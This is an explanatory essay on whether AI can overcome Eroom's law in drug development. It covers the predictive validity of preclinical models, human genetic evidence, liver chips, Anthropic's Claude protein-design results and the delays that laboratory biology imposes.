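In medicine and other fields, each advance takes more effort than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the rate of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it. They measured medical progress partly by the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, and found that medical research needed more and more effort for each unit of progress.

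Research productivity has also fallen in computer chips. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Moore's law and Eroom's law contrast less than they first appear to, because Moore's law tracks the number of transistors on a chip, while Eroom's law tracks the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending. A fall in research productivity therefore doesn't show that returns to intelligence are lower in medicine than elsewhere.

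Bloom's title, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", may not fit medicine very well, however. Scannell thinks it is still easy to propose treatments for the remaining diseases, but hard to find out which ones are good. He also sees no shortage of possible molecules or untried targets. If he is right, millions of AI researchers who only added proposals would achieve little. They would have to be better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

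### Have we already tried more intelligence?

Drug research spending rose about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while yearly approvals hardly changed, which suggests that the elasticity of approvals with respect to spending was about zero. The pessimistic reading is that the industry has already tried more scientists and better tools, and got very little for them. But the same calculation gives an elasticity of about one for the years since 2007, because spending and approvals both rose by about 55 per cent between the first and second halves of that period. Neither figure is a true elasticity, because the competition, the rules and the diseases did not stay fixed.

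Scannell makes a more careful version of the argument. Cheap DNA sequencing, X-ray images of proteins, genetically modified animals and laboratory-made human proteins were huge improvements, but none visibly raised the industry's overall productivity. He thinks anyone who expects AI to raise it should explain what makes AI different.

One possible difference is the quality of the researchers. Companies hired many more scientists, but presumably not much better ones, so we can't infer from this history what a workforce of Nobel-level researchers would achieve. Black's career suggests that talent matters, because he led the work that produced both beta blockers and the first successful drugs against stomach acid. But both times he could test his compounds in animals or animal tissue that responded much as patients do. A scientist of his ability working on Alzheimer's today has no comparable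 test and might have to invent one first.

Optimists can also say that earlier tools improved only some of the steps. Century of Bio cites a 2024 report for the American health department that puts research outside human trials at only 7 per cent of direct spending on a new drug. If a tool did all of that work perfectly and at no cost, Jones's formula gives only 1.16 times as many drugs for the same money. The effect of even excellent tools could therefore have been too small to notice in the totals. The same limit would apply to an AI that only made this early work cheaper. To do much more, AI would have to change the trials or provide better candidates for them.

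The same is true of the reply that trials and regulation caused the rise in costs. George Yancopoulos, who co-founded the drug company Regeneron in 1988, has said that a trial then cost $10,000 per patient and can now cost $500,000. With increases like that, drugs per dollar would have fallen even if researchers' thinking had improved. The decline therefore supports Teslo's view that human testing is the main constraint, and isn't evidence that researchers were thinking poorly.

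Counting approvals also gives every drug equal weight. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 helped billions of people return to normal life, whereas most new drugs are only slightly better than the old ones. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* cites an estimate by the economist Frank Lichtenberg that each extra $15 billion of pharmaceutical innovation saves 1.6 million years of life. At about $9,400 per year of life, that is very cheap. This estimate is evidence that new drugs are valuable, but not that more intelligence would produce them faster. The average drug would have had to become a hundred times better between 1950 and 2010 to cancel out Eroom's law. That seems unlikely, since most antibiotics reached patients in the first half of that period.

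Drug quality matters more for the years since 2010, when the number of approvals per dollar has been flat. Deloitte calculates that large companies could expect a 7.0 per cent return on their late-stage drugs in 2025, up from 1.2 per cent in 2022. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 per cent. One very good class of drugs can therefore greatly raise the industry's returns while adding few approvals. If AI found a few more such classes, Eroom's law, which is based on approvals per dollar, would be a poor guide to the benefit.

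### The case for gains in discovery

*AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay in Century of Bio, accepts that the cost of trials is the main cause of the decline but still expects large gains from better discovery. Its author invests in young biotechnology companies that work on discovery, and so has a financial interest in the answer.

The essay's first argument concerns small companies, which now account for about two thirds of applications to start phase I trials. They typically sell their successful drugs to large companies, which pay for phase III. Work outside human trials is about 30 per cent of a small company's spending up to the end of phase II, compared with 7 per cent of spending on the whole process. By Jones's formula, perfect and free discovery would roughly double what such a company gets for its money. Investors would gain a lot, but patients would gain less because someone still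 has to pay for phase III.

The argument about success rates matters more for patients. Drugs with genetic evidence for their mechanism are two to three times as likely to succeed. Biologics (drugs made by or from living cells, such as antibodies) have had about twice the success rate of ordinary small molecules. The essay's question is whether AI could have as large an effect as these earlier advances.

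Biologics and genetics could have improved drug development even though overall productivity fell or stayed flat, because rising standards for new drugs and costlier trials could have cancelled out the gains. Doubling the success rate can at most double the number of drugs per dollar of trial spending, which is enough to offset only nine years of Eroom's law. Now that the decline has stopped, a further doubling might raise overall productivity.

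Cheaper discovery might also attract too many competitors. Scannell thinks this has happened in cancer, where high drug prices have drawn many companies to the same few targets. He thinks failure rates may have risen as a result, though he hasn't seen a proper analysis. He expects AI to cause similar gold rushes, with much of the profit going to whoever controls the steps that are still slow. The result could be more drug candidates and more spending without many more medicines.

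Drug development depends on investors' choices as well as the science. According to the essay, small companies missed the biggest product opportunity in the industry's history because they largely ignored obesity, which didn't interest the large companies that might have bought them. A cleverer scientist at one of these small companies could have designed a GLP-1 drug and still failed to find a buyer.

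In the essay's most ambitious scenario, drug approvals rise from about 50 a year to about 500. But the scenario assumes that trials cost a tenth as much, that many run five times as fast, and that applying for approval becomes much cheaper. Most of the increase would come from changing how drugs are tested, and better discovery would supply the candidates.

### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

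Even a tool that works can take decades to produce results. Deloitte notes that each edition of its annual study since 2010 has named a technology that might restore productivity, such as genomics or personalised medicine, and that each took longer than optimists expected. It considers AI more powerful than these earlier technologies, but warns against assuming quick results.

In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell explains this kind of delay with a comparison he credits to David Shaywitz. Early American factories had one huge steam engine, which drove all the machines through belts and shafts, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with one huge electric motor and kept everything else, and productivity hardly changed. The large gains came only after they rebuilt their factories, over the next 20 or 30 years, to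 bring power directly to each workstation.

Scannell suspects that many companies that call themselves "AI-native" are still adding AI to existing ways of doing research rather than reorganizing the research around it. He says some choose a laboratory test because it is easy to automate, even if it predicts little about patients, and then use AI to screen more compounds. Nobody yet knows what a reorganized system for developing drugs would look like. Scannell calls this a sociotechnical problem, a term he takes from the innovation scholar Fred Steward. He thinks AI in drug research is less like the Moon landing, which was mainly a matter of giving engineers enough money, than like refrigerating the food supply, which required businesses, regulations and habits to change together over many years. He calls the wilder forecasts "just preposterous".

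The comparison with electrification supports high returns in the long run, since electricity did eventually transform factories. It conflicts with Amodei's forecast mainly on timing, because a 20-year reorganisation would not fit into his five to ten years. AI might shorten it because, unlike an electric motor, a capable AI could help design a better factory. But a factory owner could rebuild without anyone else changing. A drug company can reorganise its own laboratories, but the hospitals, regulators and insurers it depends on would have to change too.

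## Why better predictions can matter more than more candidates

A drug company chooses which candidates to test in people, though it can't reorganise hospitals or regulators by itself. About 93 per cent of the programmes that enter trials fail, although most of those candidates presumably looked good in cells or animals. If companies chose better, they would waste fewer trials.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes drug research as a series of such choices. Each candidate has a true value in patients, R, which nobody knows until late in the process, and a score, Y, from a preclinical model. The company scores many candidates and takes forward those that score best. The model's predictive validity, ρ (rho), is the correlation between Y and R across all the possible candidates. The scores rank candidates perfectly if ρ is 1, and choosing by score is no better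 than choosing at random if ρ is 0.

Suppose Y and R both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average. A candidate with a score of Y then has an expected true value of ρY. If a company picks the best-scoring of N candidates, the expected true value of its choice is

ρ × M(N)

where M(N) is the highest score to expect among N random draws from the curve. M is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. With a validity of 0.4 and 10,000 candidates, the company's choice has an expected value of 1.54. With a validity of 0.5 and only 1,000 candidates, it has an expected value of 1.62. The slightly better model wins with a tenth of the candidates, and the poorer one would need about 23,000 to catch up.

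| Predictive validity (ρ) | 100 candidates | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 2.92 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 | 3.51 | 3.89 |

Choosing from a hundred candidates using a model with a validity of 0.8 gives a higher expected value than choosing from a million using a model with a validity of 0.4, because M grows very slowly with the number of candidates. At 10,000 candidates, a 1% increase in validity raises the expected value by 1%, while a 1% increase in the number of candidates raises it by only about 0.06%.

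Companies care less about the average value of their choices than about the chance that a choice is good enough to become a medicine, so Scannell and Bosley calculate that chance. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved the chance more than screening ten times as many candidates, and in some cases as much as screening a hundred times as many. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a later paper by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough. If a company takes the top-ranked of 10,000 candidates, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles its chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent. With ρ still at 0.4, it would have to screen 400,000 candidates to reach 10 per cent.

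### What the model leaves out

The result applies when good candidates are rare, which Scannell and Bosley take to mean less than about one in ten. This is the case when choosing targets and molecules, but not in late trials. They also assume bell curves, although other distributions mostly gave similar answers, and they assume that the correlation holds for the very highest scores. In a real screen, a compound may score extremely well because it interferes with the test. Such false hits would make screening huge numbers of compounds even less useful than the table suggests.

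A more serious problem is that hardly anyone can measure ρ. Companies don't give patients the candidates that scored badly, so they never find out how many would have worked. Even distinguishing a validity of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of candidates. If the industry has used up its best preclinical models, as Scannell argues, average validity has fallen since 1950, and even a small fall could have cancelled huge gains in screening speed. This would explain much of Eroom's law, but nobody knows the average validity in 1950 or today.

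The comparison also leaves out cost. Raising validity by 0.1 may be worth more than screening ten times as many candidates, but engineers know how to make screening ten times cheaper, while nobody knows how to raise validity by that much for most diseases.

Extra candidates also help, and they help more when the model is good, because the formula multiplies the model's validity by a term that rises with the number of candidates. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million adds 0.20 to the expected value at a validity of 0.2, and 0.81 at a validity of 0.8. Scannell told Lubroth that it is best to have both quality and quantity.

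### What AI would have to improve

Returns to intelligence in drug discovery therefore depend heavily on whether it is used to score more candidates or to make better predictions. Suppose AI lets a company score a million candidates instead of 10,000, using a preclinical model with a validity of 0.4. The expected value rises from 1.54 to 1.95, about the same gain as from raising validity to 0.5. If AI instead raised validity to 0.8, the expected value would double from 1.54, and in the example where one candidate in 1,000 is good enough, the chance of success would rise from 5 per cent to about half.

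An AI can't raise validity just by learning to predict the results of a poor experimental model. Suppose it predicts the results of mouse experiments with a correlation of 0.9, and mouse results correlate with patient results at 0.4. If the AI has no other information about patients, its predictions will correlate with patient results at only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Even perfect predictions of the mouse results would only reach 0.4. The AI could do somewhat better if part of the problem were random noise in the mouse measurements, because it could average out the noise, but not the differences between mice and people. The same limit applies to a virtual cell if the real cell is a poor model of the disease.

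Scannell told Lubroth that giving AI data from poor models "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He and Raminderpal Singh write in Drug Target Review that some early AI companies did this.

### Antibiotics, hepatitis C and stroke

Some preclinical models are very good, including the rats used for osteoporosis drugs. Antibiotics show how much a good model can matter. Around 1930 Gerhard Domagk tested dyes, probably no more than several hundred, on mice with bacterial infections and found the first sulfa drug. By 1995 companies were screening compounds against single bacterial proteins instead. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people.

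Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds, chosen by a test with a validity of 0.8, is more likely to work than the best of ten million chosen by a test with a validity of 0.2. These validities are illustrative, and GlaxoSmithKline had a harder task because it wanted a drug that would kill many kinds of bacteria. But its screens probably did have low validity, because a compound that binds to an isolated protein may never get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium may pump it out. Domagk's tests in mice checked for all of this at once. One of his dyes protected the mice even though it did nothing in a dish, because the body converts it into its active form.

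For hepatitis C, researchers had to invent a good model. They isolated the virus in 1989 but couldn't grow it reliably in cells. About ten years later, a team built shortened versions of the virus's genome, called replicons, that copy themselves inside cells. Companies could then screen large numbers of compounds, and soon had drugs that cured the disease. Replicons had already been made for other viruses, so a better thinker might have tried them earlier. But the researchers also had to find replicons and cell lines that worked together, by growing them and selecting the ones that survived.

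Stroke researchers mostly needed to think more about the evidence they already had. A 2007 review counted 883 drugs that had shown some benefit in animals with strokes. Researchers had tested 97 of them in patients, and only two clearly worked. Tirilazad, one of the failures, was typically given ten minutes after the stroke in 19 published animal studies, but five hours after it in the human trials. Anyone who compared the two delays could have spotted the problem without a new experiment. An AI could make this comparison for every planned trial, which would save money and spare patients pointless treatment, but it wouldn't produce a drug that still works after five hours.

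Cancer researchers missed a similar warning. For decades they tested drugs on fast-growing cancer cells, and the drugs they found worked best in fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemia. Some blood cancers double in size within days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more, and researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate affects how well such drugs work. With more careful thought, they could have predicted where the drugs would fail. To find drugs for slow-growing cancers, they would also have needed a slow-growing model.

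### Human genetic evidence

Evidence from people avoids the gap between species. Inherited variants such as those in PCSK9 show what happens when a target is more or less active for a lifetime. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) measured how much this evidence improves a drug's chances of success. They collected 29,476 target-disease pairs from drug programmes begun since about 2000, and counted a pair as genetically supported if other research had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait.

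Pairs of a drug target and a disease were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to launch if genetic evidence linked the two. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from rare inherited diseases, where researchers usually know for certain which gene is responsible. Genetic support made the most difference in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works.

Only 4.8 per cent of the pairs now in trials have genetic support. If all of them had it and the ratio of 2.6 held, Chancellor's overall success rate of 6.7 per cent would rise to about 16 per cent, the rate Narasimhan hopes to reach with AI. This calculation is optimistic because most of the genetic evidence appeared after companies had chosen their targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes that nobody yet knows how much the odds improve when companies use such evidence to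 choose targets. The ratio of 2.6 is also hard to check because it relies on a commercial database, although *ct-validation* now offers an open tool for repeating the analysis.

Genetic support also doesn't guarantee an approved drug. Of 19 genes that cause inherited forms of diabetes or related syndromes, four are targets of approved drugs for type 2 diabetes. Researchers have linked another 862 genes to the disease through genome-wide association studies, which look for small DNA differences between people with and without a disease. Only three of those are targets of approved drugs that have no stronger genetic support.

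More human data keeps helping. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,526 association studies in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* and found a ratio of 2.76, with no sign that discoveries were levelling off. The ratio was 4.8 for targets where a variant changes the protein and the gene affects two to five areas of medicine. They chose these criteria by looking at past successes, so the advantage will probably be smaller for new drugs.

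Better analysis has added less so far. Most of the variants in these studies lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, so researchers have to work out which gene each one affects. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine-learning score with simply picking the nearest gene, using 992 pairs of target and disease whose drugs had either reached the market or failed. Targets picked by the nearest-gene rule had 3.8 times the odds of success of the others, and targets picked by machine learning had 3.4 times, which is not a meaningful difference. A third method, which looks for variants that change a gene's activity, had no detectable value.

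Tsepilov and colleagues, who work on the same machine-learning score, report that a revised model beats the nearest-gene rule. But they tested it on a list of known links between genes and traits, while Ji and colleagues used drug success as the test. Ji and colleagues did not test the newest methods, including those based on language models, so their results do not settle what AI can do.

Finding these links has therefore been limited more by human data than by thinking, but the reverse may be true of using them. Minikel and colleagues count about 102,000 genetically supported pairs of gene and disease, and companies have tried only 1.1 per cent of them in people. When genetic evidence did prompt a drug programme, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the discovery. Many of the untried pairs must be useless or impossible to act on with a drug, but a better judge could start identifying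 the others now from existing data.

### Predicting harm to the liver

Drugs also fail because they harm people, and ordinary preclinical models often miss the danger. The Liver-Chip, made by the company Emulate, is a small device that holds living human liver cells. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart et al.) reports using 870 chips to test 27 drugs whose effects on the human liver were already known. The chips detected 87 per cent of the harmful drugs and raised no false alarms.

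*A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process* compares this with an older method that uses small balls of liver cells. Another approach uses organoids, tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. According to *Integrated multi-omics, spatial profiling and organoid modeling drive transformative advances*, one team tested 238 marketed drugs on organoids. The table applies each method's published accuracy to 1,000 hypothetical candidates, 100 of which would damage the liver.

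| Test | Harmful candidates caught (of 100) | Safe candidates wrongly rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Balls of liver cells | 42 | 297 |
| Liver organoids | 89 | 100 |
| Liver-Chip | 87 | 0 |

A company relying on the balls of cells would throw away a third of its safe candidates, some of which might have been good medicines. The chip looks best, but it was tested on too few safe drugs for its lack of false alarms to be conclusive. Even if all 27 drugs had been safe, a test that wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe drugs on average could have flagged none of them by luck. The teams also used different sets of drugs, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

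Ewart and colleagues estimate that wide use of the chip would be worth more than $3 billion a year to the industry. The chip still could not show whether a drug works. Emulate has sent the FDA evidence to support formal approval of the chip as a test, but the agency had not decided by October 2026. In September 2026, the FDA replaced the word "animal" with "nonclinical" in many of its rules and named organ chips as an acceptable kind of test. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) notes that companies still need as much evidence as before. It also reports that developing a typical antibody drug takes 144 monkeys and similar animals, at up to $50,000 each. The total is at most $7.2 million, a tiny part of the cost of a new drug. Replacing animals would therefore matter far more if it improved predictions than if it only saved money.

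Building a chip takes laboratory work, and checking it takes a list of drugs known to have harmed people or left them unharmed. An AI can't derive that list by reasoning alone, and for a new type of drug the list may not exist yet.

Genetic data offer a cheaper way to predict safety problems. *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025) found that a side effect was twice as likely when human genetics had linked the drug's target to a similar trait. Tsepilov and colleagues found that companies had more often stopped trials for safety reasons when the target's gene was linked to many diseases, a risk that tests on cells did not reveal. The data are already public, so companies only need someone to check them.

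### Combining models that fail for different reasons

A company with several mediocre models can average their scores. If k models each have a validity of ρ and their errors are unrelated, the average has a validity of

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/k)

If four such models each have ρ = 0.4 and their errors are unrelated, combining them raises ρ to 0.66. That gain of 0.26 is much larger than the 0.1 that can offset a tenfold increase in screening. The last column of the table shows the case where the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5.

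| Number of models, each with ρ = 0.4 | Validity if errors are unrelated | Validity if errors are partly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.53 |

An unlimited number of models with partly shared errors does no better than two with unrelated errors. A twentieth study of tirilazad with another ten-minute delay would have taught researchers almost nothing. Because models can share errors, agreement between them can be a bad sign. Cancer researchers have argued over whether different collections of cancer cells give matching results, and critics complain that they don't. Scannell and colleagues point out that if the critics are right, the collections are more useful together.

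Scannell's company, Etheros, is a bet on this idea. Its compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs, with damage ranging from crushed spines to normal ageing. None of these is a good model of human dementia, but Scannell argues that they are wrong in different ways. His argument is reasonable up to a point, but the studies came from the work of one scientist, Laura Dugan, and all used laboratory animals, so they may share some errors. Scannell also has an obvious interest in believing that they don't.

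Researchers would need to test the same set of known drugs in all the models to find out which ones fail in different ways. AI could then calculate how much weight to give each model. That calculation is easy compared with the laboratory work, which few people have a reason to pay for.

### Why few people build better models

A company can patent a new molecule, but if it spends years building a better disease model and uses it to choose a target, competitors can see that target as soon as the company publishes early trial results and make their own drugs against it. Cancer researchers told Scannell that, for this reason, they couldn't justify paying for better models, even though they knew theirs were poor. Profits from the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi caused a political row, but few politicians have heard of replicons, the laboratory models that made the drug possible. In March 2022, the ten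 largest contract research companies were worth about 7.5 per cent as much as the ten largest drug companies.

Public genetic evidence could also draw companies to the same few targets, as Scannell thinks has happened in cancer. Minikel and colleagues find little sign of this so far. They argue that if crowding had used up the advantage of genetic support, such support should be much more common among current programmes than among abandoned ones, but 4.8 per cent of current programmes have it, compared with 4.2 per cent of abandoned ones.

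Academics have little incentive to check whether a mouse responds to known drugs as patients do, because the work is slow and dull and top journals rarely want the results. Scannell's cynical view is that an exciting false positive helps a career more than a boring true negative. Inside companies, scientists often know that a model is bad but keep quiet because they fear managers will cancel their project.

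Even a manager who wants better models will struggle to show what they are worth. Companies usually value a drug by multiplying fixed chances of passing each stage, as if the quality of one decision had no effect on the next. Scannell proposes splitting each chance in two:

chance of passing = (share of good drugs × chance that a good drug passes) + (share of bad drugs × chance that a bad drug passes)

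Suppose good drugs pass phase III 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 10 per cent. If half of the drugs entering phase III are good, 50 per cent will pass. If better preclinical models raise the share of good drugs to 70 per cent, 66 per cent will pass. The usual method would keep the pass rate at 50 per cent, so its estimate would leave out this improvement.

These incentives matter for AI because some of the neglected work already takes little time. Scannell and colleagues estimate that an expert could set criteria for judging animal models of Alzheimer's disease in several weeks, then assess each rodent model in another week or two, which is trivial compared with a failed trial. Yet in a review of 28 of the documents that companies prepare for doctors before phase I, fewer than a third contained any attempt to justify the choice of animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.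 AI could cut those weeks to hours, but companies that neglect this work now may continue to neglect it.

Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies working on the same disease should pay for better models together, since all of them would benefit. Drug companies already share data and set standards together, but they have done less to build models jointly. They would also have to satisfy competition regulators, and they would still have to run known drugs through each new model in a laboratory.

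## How far laboratory research can be speeded up

Almost everything AI proposes in biology, from disease models to molecules, still has to be tested in the laboratory. AI has already made some of the work around those experiments much faster, and the best measurements of this speedup come from protein design.

### Anthropic's protein binders

A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Designing a new one has usually taken a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which two Claude models did this work in a day or two.

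The models started from a long set of instructions. They chose where on each target to bind, ran publicly available design programs, improved the results over several rounds and picked 30 designs per target. People only approved access requests, ordered the proteins and kept the computers running. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then spent weeks making and testing the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder.

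The table shows the hit rate, the share of designs that bound. It gives computing time in hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI.

| Model | Set-up | Time limit | Computing limit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview | All targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | A separate session for each target | 24 hours per target | 2,500 hours per target | 35.1% |
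| Typical campaign | – | – | – | 10–15% |

Mythos Preview is the more capable model overall, but its lead in the shared sessions could be chance, because each model submitted only about 390 designs in them. Giving each target its own session made a bigger difference than the choice of model, possibly because each target then had 2,500 hours of computing instead of just under 1,000.

The less capable model, Opus 4.8, did better than Mythos Preview on one target, TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation and which the drug Humira blocks. Several expert groups have struggled to design binders for TNFα, because the binder has to fit into a groove between two proteins. Opus 4.8 designed several that worked, including some that also bound the monkey and mouse versions, which is useful for animal studies. None of Mythos Preview's designs worked, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Neither model produced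 a confirmed binder for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold on to.

In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, the computational biologist Wilke (2026) points out that Claude only ran existing design tools, and that an expert had written 16,000 words of instructions for it. He estimates that 2,500 hours of computing costs $7,000 to $10,000, roughly what leading groups already spend, so he doesn't think computing explains the high hit rates. He suspects that Claude benefited from newer tools, or looked up which settings had previously worked on these well-known targets.

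The newer tools probably explain part of the difference, since the usual rate of 10 to 15 per cent comes from a public collection that includes older designs. Looking up past successes can't explain all of it. Anthropic included two recent targets to guard against this, and for one of them Claude's best binder bound its target about 50 times as tightly as the best entry in Adaptyv's competition. A fair test of Claude's contribution would give human experts the same tools and computing power.

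A higher hit rate saves money more than time, because a laboratory can test designs in batches. If 12.5 per cent of designs bind and each succeeds or fails independently, a batch of 30 has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one binder. On hard targets, though, better designs can yield a few binders where there would otherwise be none.

The design step is much faster, but the tests are not. Adaptyv says its automated laboratory returns results in a couple of weeks. Suppose a specialist needs four weeks to design a batch and the laboratory needs two weeks to test it. If Claude cuts the design work to two days, the total falls from 42 days to 16, which is 2.6 times as fast. An AI that designed proteins instantly would make the process only three times as fast.

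A binder also needs much more work before it can become a drug. Small binders of this kind are not a standard form of medicine. According to Adaptyv, developers would have to turn the protein into a stable form that a factory can make, show that binding has the intended effect in living cells, repeat this in more realistic models such as organoids, and then show that the protein is safe and effective in animals and people. Adaptyv expects each step to be harder than the one before.

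### Savings in paperwork and at the bench

Anthropic also tested Claude on routine chemistry. Chemists check the compounds they make with one instrument that shows the structure and another that measures the purity. Claude Opus 5 processed the raw structure file in 23 minutes and the raw purity file in 19, working on both at once. Its purity figure of 96.4 per cent was close to the laboratory's 96.33.

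A chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour per sample, so the analysis was at best about 2.6 times as fast. But the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, because its chemists analyse one molecule at a time and are interrupted by other work. Most of the possible time saving therefore comes from having an analyst available immediately, and little from better or faster thinking.

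Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines. According to 龙's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, the largest savings were in paperwork. Manufacturing chemists at one partner, Enveda, spent up to 75 per cent of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed, and cut the reviewers' time from over 25 hours to under three. If the time spent on all their paperwork fell by the same proportion, the chemists could do up to three times as much work. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, which normally takes about three months.

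Other partners used Claude to design molecules. Divergence Labs, which is working on food allergies, generated about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month. Early screening found 20 that could pull IgE, the antibody behind many allergic reactions, off immune cells, and three of them worked better than the standard drug. BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in ten weeks, and the best one bound more than ten times as tightly as the original. At Generate Biomedicines, six scientists used Claude to redesign part of the genetic instructions for a cancer treatment made from immune cells. One design was about 70 per cent shorter than the standard version, and cells carrying it made about ten times as many of the receptors they use to recognise tumours.

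These are successes that Anthropic and its partners chose to publish. The time savings are relative to how long such work usually takes, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a second team doing the same job without Claude. Most of the projects have not reached human trials. The results do suggest that Claude can improve molecules as well as speed up the work on them, and a better molecule can help a patient even if it isn't developed any faster.

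Anthropic has also begun doing its own experiments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that the company aims to make all research and development in the life sciences ten times as fast.

### Laboratories run by AI

Claude designed its binders without seeing the results of any tests on them. Adaptyv calls this an open loop and says the next step is to close it, so that an AI learns from each batch before it designs the next.

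Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot scientist that had earlier identified triclosan as a possible malaria drug. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) explains that the system uses what biologists know about yeast to find a question, proposes an experiment, evaluates the result and updates its knowledge.

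AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, works with more varied equipment. According to Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), it coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument and carried out over 11,000 experimental steps. Earlier automated laboratories mostly followed fixed procedures on simple instruments. The number of steps doesn't measure how much faster the work went, but it shows that machines are taking over more kinds of hands-on work. In Jones's model, this matters more than how clever the machines are.

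Companies are also automating laboratory work. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a visit to Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots have replaced the laboratory benches in one facility. People still have to maintain these systems. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that run experiments around the clock while students fix faults remotely.

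Even with reliable robots, it is hard in biology for AI to use the results of one experiment to plan the next. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI will have to learn from sparse, late and noisy results over days to months.

### Waiting for cells, mice and deliveries

Yeast can double about every 90 minutes, but many human cancer cells take about a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, or 30 hours for yeast and nearly three weeks for the human cells. A robot that makes rapid progress with yeast would therefore make much slower progress with human cells, even if it handled them just as well.

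Animals take longer still. A mouse can breed roughly ten weeks after conception, and combining several altered genes in one animal takes several generations. Researchers then have to wait for the disease to develop before they can treat it.

New methods can remove some of these waits. Adaptyv makes the proteins it tests by running cells' protein-building machinery outside the cells, so it doesn't have to grow cells to make them. This supports Amodei's expectation that clever methods will get around biological delays. But it works here because the test only has to show whether a protein sticks to its target. A laboratory still needs living cells to find out whether the binding changes how the cells behave.

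Other delays have little to do with biology. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a protein engineering project that took six months, including time spent shipping samples. The people who ran it thought better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks, a reduction of more than 90 per cent.

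AI can help plan experiments, but a laboratory that can run continuously is expensive and hard to repair from a distance. It is also awkward for exploratory research, which often changes direction. A small project may not justify the cost of setting one up.

### A 36-month project

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate how much faster AI could make a whole project with a simple formula, which works like Amdahl's law but counts biological waiting separately:

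total time = compressible time / acceleration + non-compressible time

Compressible time is spent on work that people or machines could do faster, while non-compressible time is spent waiting for a biological process, such as cells growing or a tumour developing.

Their example is a hypothetical project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. Thinking takes 24 months, which includes planning, analysing data, writing up and getting published. Laboratory work takes the other 12, three of which are spent waiting for biological processes.

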